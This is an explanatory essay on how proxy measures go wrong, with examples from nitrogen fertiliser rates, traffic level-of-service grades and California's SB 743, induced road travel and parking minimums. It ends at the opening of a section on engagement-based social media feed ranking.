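Better nitrogen rates would help, but only to a limited extent. Palmero and colleagues estimate that Corn Belt farmers could apply 12–16% less nitrogen than the rate that maximises yield, which would reduce leaching by 13% and bring the public benefits worth $230–530 million. They call the risk to yields negligible, and their results give roughly a 71% chance of losing some yield, but only about 0.5–1.4% of it.

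Baum and colleagues' study, as summarised in CARD's *Hayes publishes in Nature Communications* (2025), suggests that cutting nitrogen from the most profitable rate to the best rate for the environment could reduce US maize output by 6% while only slightly reducing nitrogen losses. Nitrate leaches from maize fields even at the most profitable rate. Reducing leaching much further probably depends on changing what farmers grow and when they apply nitrogen, as well as how much they apply.

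### More grain with less nitrogen

Crops grown with synthetic nitrogen are usually estimated to feed nearly half of the world's people, or about four billion. *A new perspective when examining maize fertilizer nitrogen use efficiency, incrementally* describes three sets of American trials in which fertilising at the most profitable rate raised average maize yields by 59%, 86% and 91% over no fertiliser. High yields also let farmers grow the same amount of food on less land. In the worked example, the first 180 pounds of nitrogen add 99 bushels and the next 60 add one, so a farmer can leave out the last 60 pounds and keep almost all of the benefit.

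The largest attempt to do this took place in China. *Pursuing sustainable productivity with millions of smallholder farmers* (Cui et al., 2018) describes a programme that reached 20.9 million farmers between 2005 and 2015. Researchers used thousands of field trials to work out local advice on varieties, sowing dates, planting density and fertiliser, and local advisers and companies helped farmers follow it. Average yields of maize, rice and wheat rose by about 11%, while nitrogen use fell by 15–18%. Over the ten years, farmers grew 33 million tonnes more grain and used 1.2 million tonnes less nitrogen.

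American farmers could not expect to save as much by following the same advice, because many Chinese farmers had started with far more nitrogen than their crops needed. The programme also changed several things at once, so its results don't show what cutting nitrogen alone would have done.

China's government adopted a plan in 2015 to stop the growth in fertiliser use by 2020, and national use has fallen since. Later evidence from the North China Plain supports the programme's approach. *Optimizing Agronomic, Environmental, Health and Economic Performances in Summer Maize Production* reports a 12-season trial in which applying more than about 160 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare did not raise the yield. From 2012 the researchers changed the sowing date and planted the maize more densely. Officials had damaged harvests in 1958 by taking close planting to extremes, but the researchers checked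 the results, and average yields at the recommended nitrogen rate rose from 9.4 to 11.3 tonnes per hectare.

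## Road design judged by drivers' delay

Yield goals leave out what happens to nitrogen downstream. Similarly, American engineers grade roads by how long drivers wait, not by how far people have to travel. Delay is worth reducing, but people travel to reach work, shops, schools and friends, and these can all be far from home even in a city with fast roads.

For decades California used the grades for drivers' delay to decide which new buildings harmed the environment. The test tended to favour homes on the edge of the city over homes near shops and jobs.

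### Six grades for traffic

The grade, known as level of service, runs from A to F and comes from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American handbook on how much traffic a road can carry. Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service* describes how the grades came about. The manual's first edition, in 1950, distinguished "possible capacity", the most traffic a real road could carry, from "practical capacity", the most it could carry before drivers suffered unreasonable delay or danger. The committee behind the manual later wanted a single definition of capacity and a separate way to describe the quality of the drive.

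In 1963 a task force of five government engineers turned this idea into letter grades from A to F. E stood for possible capacity, C for practical capacity, and B for practical capacity on rural roads. D was the heaviest traffic that engineers had seen roads sustain from day to day, particularly on Californian freeways. The task force added A because the chief engineer of the New Jersey Turnpike wanted a higher standard for drivers who paid a toll. F, for traffic that had broken down, was an afterthought.

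The original grades came from work on motorways, but later editions of the manual extended them to other roads. At traffic lights the grade now depends on control delay, the average extra time each vehicle spends because of the signal. Weiss, Buckmaster and Carbee (2025), in *Re-Examining Level of Service as a Measure of Effectiveness for Roadway Improvements*, a review for Ohio's transport department, give short descriptions of traffic at each grade. The table sets them beside the manual's limits for a junction with signals:

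| Grade | Traffic on the road | Average delay at traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Free flow at high speed | up to 10 seconds |
| B | Stable, with speeds slightly restricted | 10–20 seconds |
| C | Stable, but most drivers can't choose their speed | 20–35 seconds |
| D | Close to unstable, with little room to manoeuvre | 35–55 seconds |
| E | Unstable, with possible short stoppages | 55–80 seconds |
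| F | Breakdown | over 80 seconds |

The letters look like school marks, which makes them easy to explain to a city council but misleading. If a road gets an A at rush hour, the public has built it much larger than it needs to be. Average delay is also calculated per vehicle, so a bus with 50 passengers counts the same as a car carrying one person. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the standard behind the grades as free-flowing car traffic.

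Many states set a minimum level-of-service grade for new roads. The National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025), a survey of state practice, reports that Florida aims for a D in urban areas and a C elsewhere during peak hours. Missouri typically tests a design against the traffic it expects in 20 years. In Illinois, engineers may build an interchange if a junction would otherwise get an E or F. Such rules can lead a state to size a road for the peak-hour traffic it expects in 20 years.

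### How delay became an environmental harm

The California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 state law, requires public agencies to examine the environmental effects of most projects they approve. The agency, usually a city or county, chooses a threshold above which an effect counts as significant. If a project may exceed the threshold and the developer can't reduce the effect below it, the agency must prepare a full environmental report. The developer has to reduce the harm where feasible, and generally pays for the report and the remedy.

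The act did not require agencies to use level of service, but according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis*, it became the de facto test of a project's effect on transport. Cars waiting at lights do pollute, but this was an odd way to measure environmental harm because the test measured drivers' delay, and a project could pass it while adding a great deal of driving.

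According to the department's case study, agencies flagged infill projects (new buildings on unused land inside a town) because the roads around them were already congested, even when the projects added relatively little traffic. Projects in outlying areas added much more traffic but went ahead because they didn't seem to cause congestion nearby. Judging projects by drivers' delay could also lead developers in town to narrow the pavement and widen the road. Agencies presumed that bus and cycle schemes would slow cars, so a plan to help people drive less could count as damage to the environment.

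### The same 200 homes in two places

Suppose a developer wants to build 200 homes, and the residents of each home make eight car trips a day. The average trip is 4 miles if the homes are in town and 12 miles if they are at the edge of the city. Of the day's trips, 100 pass through the nearest large junction during the evening rush hour.

| | In town | At the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Car trips a day | 1,600 | 1,600 |
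| Extra driving a day | 6,400 miles | 19,200 miles |
| Average delay at the junction | rises from 52 to 57 seconds | rises from 14 to 15 seconds |
| Grade | falls from D to E | stays at B |
| Result | fails | passes |

The homes at the edge produce three times as much driving, but their cars spread out over many distant roads and add too little delay at any one junction to change its grade. The town project fails partly because earlier projects have already used up most of the 55 seconds of delay that a D allows, and whoever builds next has to pay for the problem.

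The developer can add a lane to the junction, which makes the road harder to cross on foot, or build fewer homes. If each extra car adds the same delay, the junction can take another 60 cars, enough for 120 homes, before its grade drops to E. Building only 120 homes saves each driver at the junction two seconds. But if somebody builds the other 80 at the edge of the city, the two projects together generate 3,840 + 7,680 = 11,520 miles of driving a day, 80% more than the 6,400 miles if all 200 were built on the original site.

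The figures in this example are accurate, but the test leaves out how far the new residents drive, and it protects drivers who already use the junction. No traffic study counts the loss to people who would have lived in the unbuilt homes, because they aren't there yet.

### Why widened roads fill up

Adding a lane often doesn't reduce delay for long. A faster road makes driving cheaper in time, so people make trips they would have skipped, choose shops further away or move further out, and firms send more lorries. This extra driving is induced travel. Researchers measure it with an elasticity:

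elasticity = percentage change in miles driven / percentage change in lane miles,

where a lane mile is one mile of one lane. If the elasticity is 1, a city that adds 10% more lanes gets 10% more driving, and each lane is as crowded as before. If it is 0.75, driving rises by 7.5% and traffic per lane falls by only about 2%.

Estimating this number is difficult because officials build roads where they expect traffic. A simple comparison can't tell whether the roads brought the cars or the cars brought the roads. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, tackled the problem with data on 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their basic equation is

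ln(Q) = a + ρ ln(R) + other factors + error,

where Q is the distance driven on a city's interstate highways, R is the length of their lanes and ρ is the elasticity.

They estimated ρ in three ways. Comparing cities with one another, after allowing for population and geography, gave 0.86. This estimate could be wrong if cities with many roads differ in some other way that affects driving. So they also looked at how each city changed from one decade to the next, which removes lasting differences between cities, and got 1.00. That estimate could still be wrong if officials add lanes just as traffic is about to grow for other reasons.

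The third method used plans and routes that had influenced where highways went but were made by people who could not have anticipated modern traffic: a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railway lines of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Many interstates follow these old routes. The elasticity was again about 1.

The third method depends on controlling properly for population, because the 1947 plan was designed to link large cities, which have more traffic anyway. It also works only for interstates. For other major urban roads, Duranton and Turner could only compare cities directly. They found elasticities between 0.66 and 0.90 after controlling for population, so the evidence that these roads fill up completely is weaker.

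Duranton and Turner estimate that at most about 10% of the extra traffic on a new interstate comes from other roads. They attribute 19–29% to lorries and other commercial driving, 9–39% to residents who drive more and 5–21% to people moving into the city. They also found no evidence that public transport reduces driving. This fits the same explanation, because other drivers can take the place of those who switch to a train.

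Most of the growth in American driving had causes other than new roads, even at an elasticity of 1. In the average city in the study, interstate lanes grew by 12% between 1983 and 2003, while driving on them more than doubled and traffic per lane nearly doubled. At that elasticity, the new lanes account for an increase in driving of only about 12%.

Earlier studies, mostly of California or of whole states, generally put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Later estimates from abroad are closer to 1. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* summarises two studies, one of Japan and one of 545 European cities, which both found that driving grew roughly in proportion to motorway capacity.

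Houston's Katy Freeway is a well-known case of a widened road that became congested again. Texas finished widening it in 2008, to as many as 26 lanes counting the service roads alongside. Rush-hour journeys took about 30% longer in the morning and 55% longer in the evening in 2014 than in 2011, according to Houston TranStar, the region's traffic agency. Houston was growing fast, so the new lanes didn't cause all of the extra traffic. The comparison starts in 2011, so it doesn't show whether journeys had become slower than before the widening.

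Adding room to roads to reduce delay is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure. An engineer sees that roads with more room have less delay, but adding room changes how many people drive, so the old relationship between room and delay no longer holds.

### What the extra trips are worth

Induced travel has some value, because a faster road can let somebody visit a relative or take a better job. A full road may therefore be a useful one. Evaluating the road means comparing what the new trips are worth with what the planners promised.

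Suppose 1,000 drivers use a road at rush hour and the trip takes 30 minutes. Planners expect a new lane to cut the trip to 25 minutes, saving drivers 5,000 minutes in total. But the faster road attracts 100 new drivers, and the trip settles at 29 minutes. The original drivers save one minute each, or 1,000 minutes in total.

The new drivers gain less than a minute each, because they would already have been making the trip if it had been worth 30 minutes to them, and would still stay at home if it were worth less than 29. On average they gain about half a minute, or 50 minutes in all. The total benefit is 1,050 minutes, about a fifth of the forecast, before accounting for the noise and exhaust from 100 more cars.

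The objection is right that the extra trips have value, but that value doesn't restore the original case for the road. The more readily people respond to a faster road, the less each of them gains from it. A working-paper version of Duranton and Turner's study estimated that demand for driving is very elastic, meaning that a small saving in time attracts many more drivers. It concluded that American cities had more roads than was optimal as long as drivers didn't pay for the congestion they caused. The published version names congestion charges as the main remaining way to reduce traffic. A charge discourages the trips that matter least to the people making them, which makes the road faster for everyone else.

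### Measuring access instead of speed

An alternative is to measure access, meaning how many useful places a person can reach in a given time. One simple measure counts the jobs within 30 minutes of a home:

access = sum of the jobs at every place with a travel time of 30 minutes or less.

In a hypothetical compact city with 1,000 jobs per square mile, traffic moves at 16 miles an hour, while in a spread-out one with 100 jobs per square mile it moves at 40. In half an hour, a driver can go 8 miles in the compact city and 20 in the spread-out one. If people could drive in a straight line in any direction, they could reach about 201,000 jobs in the compact city and about 126,000 in the spread-out one. The spread-out city would score better on drivers' delay, even though its drivers could reach fewer jobs.

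The same is true of the 200 homes. At these speeds, a 4-mile trip in town takes 15 minutes and a 12-mile trip from the edge takes 18, so residents at the edge spend 3 minutes longer travelling despite the faster road.

Access is closer to what people want from transport, but it would also need monitoring if used as a target. Someone has to choose which destinations and modes of travel to include, and what time limit to set. With a 30-minute limit, a job 31 minutes away is not counted. A planner could raise the score by cutting the trip to one large office park from 31 minutes to 30, without helping anyone whose journey takes an hour.

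### California's switch to miles driven

In 2013 California passed Senate Bill 743 (SB 743), which told state officials to find a replacement for level of service in environmental reviews. Its stated aims included lower emissions and "clean, efficient access to destinations". The law required the change only near major public transport stops, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2059* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, but officials chose to apply it across the state. The new measure is vehicle miles travelled, the total distance people drive because of a project. It became compulsory in July 2020.

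State officials chose miles driven partly because it is linked to greenhouse gases, other pollution and health, and partly because agencies already used it to study air quality. The U.S. Department of Transportation points out that miles driven doesn't measure access either. A person who stays at home because they have no affordable way to reach a doctor adds no miles.

The state recommends that new homes generate at least 15% less driving per resident than the existing average for the city or region. Offices should meet the same test per employee, and large shops shouldn't increase total driving in the area. Some projects can skip the detailed study, including small ones, affordable housing and projects near public transport. These thresholds are only advice, but many local governments follow them because they are easier to defend in court.

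In the example, each home in town generates 32 miles of driving a day, and each home at the edge generates 96. Suppose the average home in the region generates 60, and all homes have the same number of residents. The threshold is then 51 miles, so the project in town passes and the one at the edge fails. The developer of the edge project would have to cut driving by 47% to pass, which would be very hard if the nearest shop is several miles away.

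### Where the old grade survives

Level of service has survived outside environmental review because SB 743 didn't stop cities from using it in their own planning rules. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, collected information on 274 of the state's 539 cities and counties. *Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Instead of Level of Service as a Metric* (Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy, 2024) reports that all 274 acknowledged the change and 181 had set specific thresholds for miles driven. The researchers could determine whether 171 of the 274 still used level of service for other purposes, and all 171 did.

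A second Davis team surveyed planning directors in 2024 and received responses from 94 cities and counties, about 17% of those it asked. *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?* (Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin, 2024) reports that 83% of the respondents still required developers to study delay before getting a permit, and only 15% had reduced their requirements.

Level of service does less damage in this role than it used to, at least in some cities. One planner told the Davis researchers that a delay study might now cover only the adjacent junctions, whereas an environmental review would typically have covered 30. A consultant estimated that in urban areas, studying miles driven and dealing with any excess costs 5–10% of what the same work cost for delay. Another interviewee said that "SB 743 is what you make of it", because a city that wants to obstruct growth can still use level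 of service to do so.

Most planning directors in the survey (60%) reported no conflict between the two measures. A city can sometimes improve both by adding cycle lanes, allowing shops near homes or requiring fewer parking spaces. The conflict is harder to avoid when a city widens a road to reduce delay, because the extra lane counts as a source of new driving.

Nobody has yet shown how much SB 743 has changed what people build or how far they drive. Of the planning directors surveyed, 42% expected fewer projects with significant transport effects than under the old test, and 43% expected more. The expected increase was mostly in less densely built cities, which is consistent with the law working as intended. But 55% didn't expect the location of projects that need remedies to change. These figures are planners' opinions, and the pandemic disrupted driving in the year the rule took effect.

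Local governments could learn more by checking whether completed projects produce as much driving as their developers predicted, but few do. Only 38% of the jurisdictions that Volker and colleagues studied mentioned monitoring the measures meant to reduce driving, and most of those gave almost no guidance on how to do it. The researchers suggest counting the cars that enter and leave a project, which is simple and gives consistent figures over time. Trip counts don't show how far each car goes, so a city would also need surveys or location data.

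### Objections from builders and rural counties

Miles driven is also a proxy, and one problem with it is that developers in many places now have to satisfy both the miles-driven test and the delay test. In Barbour and colleagues' survey, 40% of the planners who answered said that meeting both cost slightly more than dealing with delay alone had, and 26% said it cost much more. Costs tended to be lower in dense cities. The answers are secondhand because the researchers asked planners, not developers, and about a third of those surveyed didn't answer the question.

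The number is also less certain than a count of cars at a junction, because a city has to estimate how far the residents of an unbuilt home will drive. Cities usually use a computer model for this, and different models give different results. Davis Vanguard's *California's VMT Problem* (2025) reports on a comparison in which one model placed 62% of people in Los Angeles in areas with little driving, while the state's own model placed 40% there. Homes in such areas are often exempt from the detailed study, so the choice of model can determine how quickly someone gets a permit.

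Comparing each neighbourhood with a regional average also makes the test easier in regions where people already drive a lot. Homes that generate 50 miles of driving a day pass where the regional average is 80 and the threshold is 68, but fail where the average is 40 and the threshold is 34, although the effect on the climate is the same.

In 2025 California exempted urban infill housing from review under the environmental act, and so from the miles-driven test. *CEQA Relief for Housing in Budget Trailer Bills* (2025), by CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, summarises the change. The test now applies to housing mostly outside built-up areas, where driving is hardest to reduce. The same legislation created a statewide scheme that lets developers and road builders offset extra driving by helping to pay for affordable housing, possibly far from their own projects.

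Rural counties object that their residents have little choice but to drive. Distances are long, buses are scarce, and paying for cycle paths or bus services may do almost nothing to reduce driving. Road agencies there also say that many of their projects are meant to prevent crashes or give people a way out during a wildfire, and that paying to offset extra driving takes money from this work.

It is also unclear how much new driving a wider rural road creates. If traffic already flows freely, an extra lane saves little time, so it gives people little reason to drive more. In *Investigating the Ability to Assess VMT Impacts of Rural Capacity-Enhancing Projects*, Dion, Patire and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in county records from 1990 to 2024. They found no consistently strong or stable relationship between road capacity and driving in rural counties, where changes in population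 and jobs often explained more.

Rural roads may still induce travel. Dion and colleagues warn that the records are poor, with few permanent traffic counters and inconsistent figures for road length, and they didn't try to establish cause and effect. But they do show that the usual urban elasticities are an unreliable basis for a rural forecast. The calculator the state recommends uses 1.00 for interstates and 0.75 for other large roads, and its designers had already warned against using it in rural counties.

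Dion and colleagues also describe an earlier check of 15 rural road projects, which compared the recorded growth in driving with forecasts based on the calculator and population trends. Most forecasts were too high, though nearly always by less than 20%.

In 2026 the legislature sided with the rural counties by passing Assembly Bill 2059, which became law on 27 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2059* (2026). Under the law, a transport project is presumed to have no significant effect on miles driven if at least 70% of it lies in nonmetropolitan counties. An earlier version of the bill set the share at 80% and counted 22 counties as nonmetropolitan. The law covers projects that formally begin a full environmental review by the end of 2031. By the end of 2030, the state's transport department must publish advice on reducing miles driven in nonmetropolitan counties.

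In the opinion piece *CEQA Reform Bill Will Get Final Assembly Hearing on Wednesday*, environmental planner Noonan (2026) objected that the bill would allow new roads and highways that the existing test would have stopped, and could change how rural California develops. In its analysis, the Assembly expected few large highway expansions in small rural counties, so the effect may be limited. But the law replaces an uncertain estimate with a presumption of no significant effect, so agencies will have less reason to collect the data that could correct it.

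### Virginia and Ohio

Other states have been more cautious about replacing delay as a measure. *Exploring the Use of VMT as an Evaluation Metric* (2026), a review for Virginia's transport department, found that the state already used miles driven in several parts of its planning, such as estimating emissions and exposure to crashes. The review recommends only that the department weigh the pros and cons when it updates its guidance, and warns that planners need to be careful when using miles driven as a proxy for environmental health or good urban growth.

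Estimates of induced travel depend heavily on the area planners study. If a wider road draws cars from a parallel street, driving on that road goes up even if total driving in the district doesn't. A study of only the widened road would therefore exaggerate the effect, while one that covered too small an area around it could miss long trips from new suburbs.

Ohio's transport department worried that designing for the rush hour might leave it with more road than it needed or could afford to maintain. Weiss and colleagues suggest that engineers report total miles, hours and delay across the whole area in their larger traffic simulations, and test how a design performs if traffic is higher or lower than forecast. They also advise trying cheap measures such as better signal timing before rebuilding a road, but they don't recommend giving up level of service. One of the national guides they reviewed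 goes further, and its test of a street's layout is how well it works for everyone over 24 hours, including the many hours when an extra lane would be almost empty.

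## Minimum parking requirements

Most American cities require developers to build a minimum number of parking spaces, based on the type and size of the building. A typical rule requires ten spaces for every 1,000 square feet of restaurant. Cities adopted these minimums to stop cars from spilling over onto nearby streets, where drivers were circling looking for a space. The wider goal is for people to reach the places they want to go, but parking only helps those who drive.

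Columbus, Ohio, introduced the first known parking requirement for flats in 1923. *The Impacts of Minimum Parking Requirements* (UCLA Center for Parking Policy, 2026), a research review, cites a survey in which 17% of cities had such rules in 1946 and 70% had them five years later. The rules also grew stricter. In 1954 Columbus required 100 spaces for a building with 100 one-bedroom flats, and by 2022 it required 150, according to the news site CT Mirror. Over the years, its minimum for a 2,500-square-foot restaurant rose from 9 spaces to 34. In 2021 a review commissioned by the city concluded that its requirements were "not effective" and "often poorly matched to true parking demand" (Gould, *Shifting Gears*, 2022).

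### From a count to a legal minimum

Much of the criticism of these rules comes from Donald Shoup, a professor of urban planning in Los Angeles. His paper *The Trouble with Minimum Parking Requirements* (2001) cites a survey that asked planning directors in 144 cities how they set their parking requirements. The two most common answers were looking at what nearby cities required and consulting the handbooks of the Institute of Transportation Engineers.

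The institute's handbook *Parking Generation* gave a rate for each of 101 types of building, based on the largest number of cars surveyors found parked there. They counted mostly in suburbs with little public transport, and the handbook's ideal survey site had plenty of parking. Parking was probably free at most of these sites, since drivers paid for it on only 1% of American car trips. Half the rates were each based on four or fewer studies, and 22% were based on one. The rate for technical colleges came from counting the cars at one college for one hour.

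The sample for fast-food restaurants was unusually large, at 18 studies, although Shoup (2003) calculates in *Truth in Transportation Planning* that these covered only about 11 restaurants. The peak number of parked cars ranged from 3.55 to 15.92 per 1,000 square feet of floor area. The handbook reported an average of 9.95 and an R² of 0.038, which means that a line fitted to floor area accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the number of parked cars.

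The line that best fitted the counts was

parked cars = 20 + 1.95 × floor area in thousands of square feet.

Multiplying the floor area by 9.95 gives very different answers:

| Floor area, square feet | Cars predicted by the average rate | Cars predicted by the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 30 |

The average rate predicts 50 cars at the largest of these restaurants, more than the surveyors found at any restaurant in the sample. The fitted line isn't reliable either, because the data are consistent with anything from three fewer cars to seven more for each extra 1,000 square feet. Shoup calculates that guessing 26 cars for every restaurant would have been about as accurate as using the rate. Bigger restaurants probably attract more cars, but this sample was too small and varied to show how many more.

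The handbook printed a warning about the low R² on the same page. Even so, the median American requirement for fast-food restaurants was 10 spaces per 1,000 square feet, almost exactly the handbook's average.

Using an average as a minimum causes waste even when the average is accurate. A restaurant with demand as low as the lowest count would have to build nearly three times as many spaces as its customers use at the busiest hour. A restaurant with unusually high demand could build extra spaces without a rule.

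### How free parking raises the next count

The counts of parked cars were probably accurate, but they showed how many people drive to a place where parking is free and plentiful. Once a city requires that much parking everywhere, spaces become so common that owners can rarely charge for them. More people then drive, so the next surveyor finds more parked cars.

A housing lottery in San Francisco shows how strongly parking can affect car ownership. Winners of an affordable flat usually accept whichever one the city offers, so the households with parking were not mainly those that had looked for it. In buildings without parking, 38% of households owned a car, compared with more than 81% in buildings with at least one space per flat. The UCLA review reports a similar result after researchers allowed for income and access to other transport.

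Suppose a surveyor is choosing between two such buildings, each with 100 flats. About 81 households own a car in the building with ample parking, and 38 do in the other. The handbook advises picking the first, so the surveyor reports that each flat needs about 0.8 spaces. The city rounds this up and requires one space per flat. Every new building then resembles the one in the survey, and later surveys seem to show that the city was right. Those surveys include no new buildings like the second, because the city no longer allows them.

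This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, because requiring parking spaces changes the number of cars being counted. The feedback loop doesn't necessarily raise the minimum forever, since a household can use only so many cars. But it can keep the minimum well above the number of spaces people would choose if they paid for parking separately.

Shoup describes a longer version of the loop that includes the road network. Engineers also count car trips to buildings with free parking, and road planners use these counts to decide how much traffic new roads must carry. Other planners then limit how much people can build, so that traffic doesn't exceed the roads' capacity. These limits spread homes and shops further apart, so more people need a car.

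The institute has since published a fifth edition of its handbook, with 60% new data and separate estimates for city centres, dense urban districts, suburbs and rural areas, according to SSTI's *ITE takes on parking minimums and manuals* (2019). The separate estimates make cities less likely to apply suburban counts to their centres, but a count in the centre still depends on what drivers there pay to park.

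### The land one small restaurant needs

A parking space takes up about 330 square feet, including access lanes. Under a requirement of 10 spaces per 1,000 square feet of floor area, a single-storey restaurant of 3,000 square feet needs 30 spaces, or 9,900 square feet of tarmac. The car park is 3.3 times the size of the restaurant, which occupies 23% of the land.

On a plot 100 feet deep, the restaurant takes up 30 feet of street without its car park and 129 feet with it. A row of ten such businesses would be 300 feet long without parking, which takes just over a minute to walk. With the required parking, it would be 1,290 feet long and take about five minutes to walk, mostly past parked cars. This gives customers who would have walked between shops a reason to drive, which adds to the number of parked cars counted at each one.

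Housing needs a lot of land for parking too. The 150 spaces that Columbus required for 100 one-bedroom flats would cover 49,500 square feet, more than an acre. A developer can save land by stacking the spaces in a garage, but that costs much more.

### Did the minimums keep streets clear?

The UCLA review concludes that minimums can often prevent crowded kerbs and reduce the number of drivers circling for a space, as cities intended. They have usually done so by producing far more parking than drivers use. A study of 13 shopping centres in San Jose, California, found their car parks between 29% and 78% full at noon on a Saturday in December. Another study, of 27 mixed-use districts, found that they had on average 65% more parking than they needed, even allowing for 15% of spaces to stay free. Districts that had reported a shortage still had 45% too much.

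Minimum requirements don't cause all of these empty spaces, since banks, grocery stores and commercial chains often build more parking than a city requires. But at 21 affordable housing sites in San Diego, where the city required between 1 and 2.25 spaces per flat, researchers found 0.53 parked cars per occupied flat at night.

Private parking can also make street parking scarcer, because a driveway needs a gap in the kerb where nobody else can park. In part of San Francisco's Mission District, driveways had removed 356 of 878 street spaces. The area had 883 registered cars, so without the driveways all but five could have parked on the street at once. Many people don't park in their garages anyway; in the New York region, fewer than 13% of garage owners did.

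The San Francisco lottery winners who had less parking were less likely to drive to work, but researchers found no harm to their employment, their ability to change jobs or the length of their commutes. San Francisco has good public transport by American standards, so the result may not hold in a town without buses.

### What parking adds to the cost of a home

Across 17 American cities, building a parking space costs an average of about $52,000 in an above-ground garage and $73,000 underground, excluding land. The UCLA review cites an estimate that required underground parking makes up 27% of the construction cost of a small studio flat, compared with 17% for a two-bedroom flat. Parking requirements therefore add proportionally more to the cost of the cheapest homes. About seven in ten American households without a car have a parking space included with their home.

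Adding one flat can also sharply raise the cost of parking. One Los Angeles developer wanted to build eight flats where the city required 2.25 spaces each, or 18 in all. A single underground level could hold 16. The eighth flat would have required a second level, so the developer built seven.

The only known before-and-after study of a new minimum comes from Oakland, California, which began requiring one space per flat in 1961, when developers had been building about 0.6 per flat. Construction costs rose by 18% per flat, the median number of flats in a new development fell by 36%, and land values fell by a third. Other things may have changed in Oakland at the same time, and according to the UCLA review, research on homes that were never built relies heavily on interviews, models and individual cases. As with the town project that failed the test for drivers' delay, no count includes the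 people who would have lived in those homes.

### What developers built after repeal

Buffalo, New York, abolished its parking minimums in 2017. Researchers compared the parking in new developments with what the old rules would have required and found 21% fewer spaces overall. Of these developments, 47% had fewer spaces than the old minimum, though 83% still provided some parking. Mixed-use projects accounted for the whole decline, with 53% fewer spaces. Such projects can share spaces, for example between office workers by day and residents by night. Purely residential and purely commercial projects still provided more spaces than the old rules had required.

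In Seattle, researchers examined 868 housing developments in central districts and near public transport. The city had abolished the minimum for 570 of them and reduced it for the rest. Developers built 40% less parking than the old rules would have required. The researchers estimate that this saved $537 million in construction costs over five years.

The UCLA review compares 12 places, of which nine saw less parking than the old minimum and three saw more. These six show the range:

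| Place | New parking compared with the old minimum | Developments with some parking on site |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 70% less | 55% |
| London | 48% less | 75% |
| Seattle | 40% less | 70% |
| Buffalo | 21% less | 83% |
| Grand Rapids, city centre | 23% more | – |
| Washington, D.C., city centre | 139% more | – |

Washington's old minimum was as low as 0.25 spaces per flat. Developers built far more than that, so ending it made little difference. London introduced maximums when it dropped its minimums, but researchers attributed 98% of the decline in parking there to the end of the minimums.

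Comparing the parking in new buildings with the old legal minimum can exaggerate the effect of repeal, because cities often granted exceptions while the old rules were in force. In Koreatown, Los Angeles, for example, new buildings near rail stations had 88% of the parking the city required. If Los Angeles had then repealed the rule and developers had changed nothing, the comparison would still have shown a 12% fall.

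Repeal also affects only new construction. Even if new buildings come with fewer parking spaces, those spaces still add to the city's total, which can keep rising for years.

### The case for keeping minimums

A developer who leaves out parking saves money, but the neighbours may lose their spaces on the street. A building like the one in San Francisco, with 100 flats and no parking, would still have 38 households with at least one car. If the street has only ten free spaces, someone will have to park a long way from home, which is hardest on older and disabled people. A representative of small towns in Connecticut told legislators that badly parked cars could block fire hydrants, snow ploughs and emergency vehicles. Some opponents of repeal expect developers to keep the savings instead of lowering rents.

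Crowded streets are a real problem, but requiring 100 spaces is a poor way to deal with 38 cars if the spaces themselves bring the number of car-owning households to 81. Shoup proposes charging for street parking instead. Drivers then have a reason to leave sooner, rent a space elsewhere or do without a car, and people who don't drive no longer pay for other people's parking.

This works only if the city manages its streets. Gould, who supports repeal, told the news service Stateline that many towns aren't ready to do so. In her neighbourhood in Portland, Oregon, a 12-storey affordable housing block was going up near the light rail line, and she worried that the city had not done enough about street parking before the residents arrived.

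### Reforms up to late 2026

From 2017 to July 2026, 116 American cities abolished all their parking minimums, and from 2019 at least 14 states passed laws to reduce or end them. These counts come from the Parking Reform Network, which campaigns against minimums. California's law, in force since 2023, bars cities from requiring parking for homes or businesses within half a mile of a public transport station. Oregon restricts or prohibits minimums in 48 cities. In July 2026 North Carolina's governor signed a law ending them in most of the state's counties.

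Since 1 June 2026, Illinois has prohibited parking minimums within half a mile of rail stations and an eighth of a mile of most fixed public transport routes. Montero (2026), in *Illinois already killed parking mandates. Chicago should finish the job*, calculates that the ban covers 84% of Chicago's land and 96% of its residents. Montero, who chairs a local campaign group, complains that the city's plan for applying the law is needlessly complicated. *No Parking Any Time* (2026), a law review article, argues that state laws of this kind do the most good when they are clear and leave cities few ways around them.

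CT Mirror reports that Virginia's new law prohibits parking minimums within half a mile of public transport stations, but Stolley, in *New Virginia law caps parking minimums near transit*, writes that it limits how much parking a locality can require there. Stolley's account is probably right, since it cites the subsection that sets the limit.

In November 2026 Boston's city council voted 8–4 to stop requiring parking for new housing, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *City council votes 8-4 to eliminate off-street parking requirement for new housing* (2026). Developers could still include parking if they expected residents to want it. The city's Zoning Commission had not yet approved the change when Planetizen's *Boston City Council votes to no longer mandate parking in residential developments* (2026) appeared on 23 November.

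## Facebook and YouTube: choosing what the feed should maximise

American cities based their parking rules on counts of parked cars, and the rules then changed how many people drove. Social media companies also influence the behaviour they measure. They rank posts by how users have behaved in the past, but users can only click, watch or comment on what the company shows them. Feeds change much faster than cities, because a company can rewrite its ranking formula within weeks and apply it to billions of people.

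Users want time well spent, such as catching up with friends or learning something useful. The proxy for this is engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. The companies also want advertising revenue, which usually grows with engagement.

### How a feed ranks posts

When somebody opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts from friends, groups and accounts the person may never have heard of. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), describes one model that narrows millions of videos to a few hundred and a second that scores those.

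To score a post, models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

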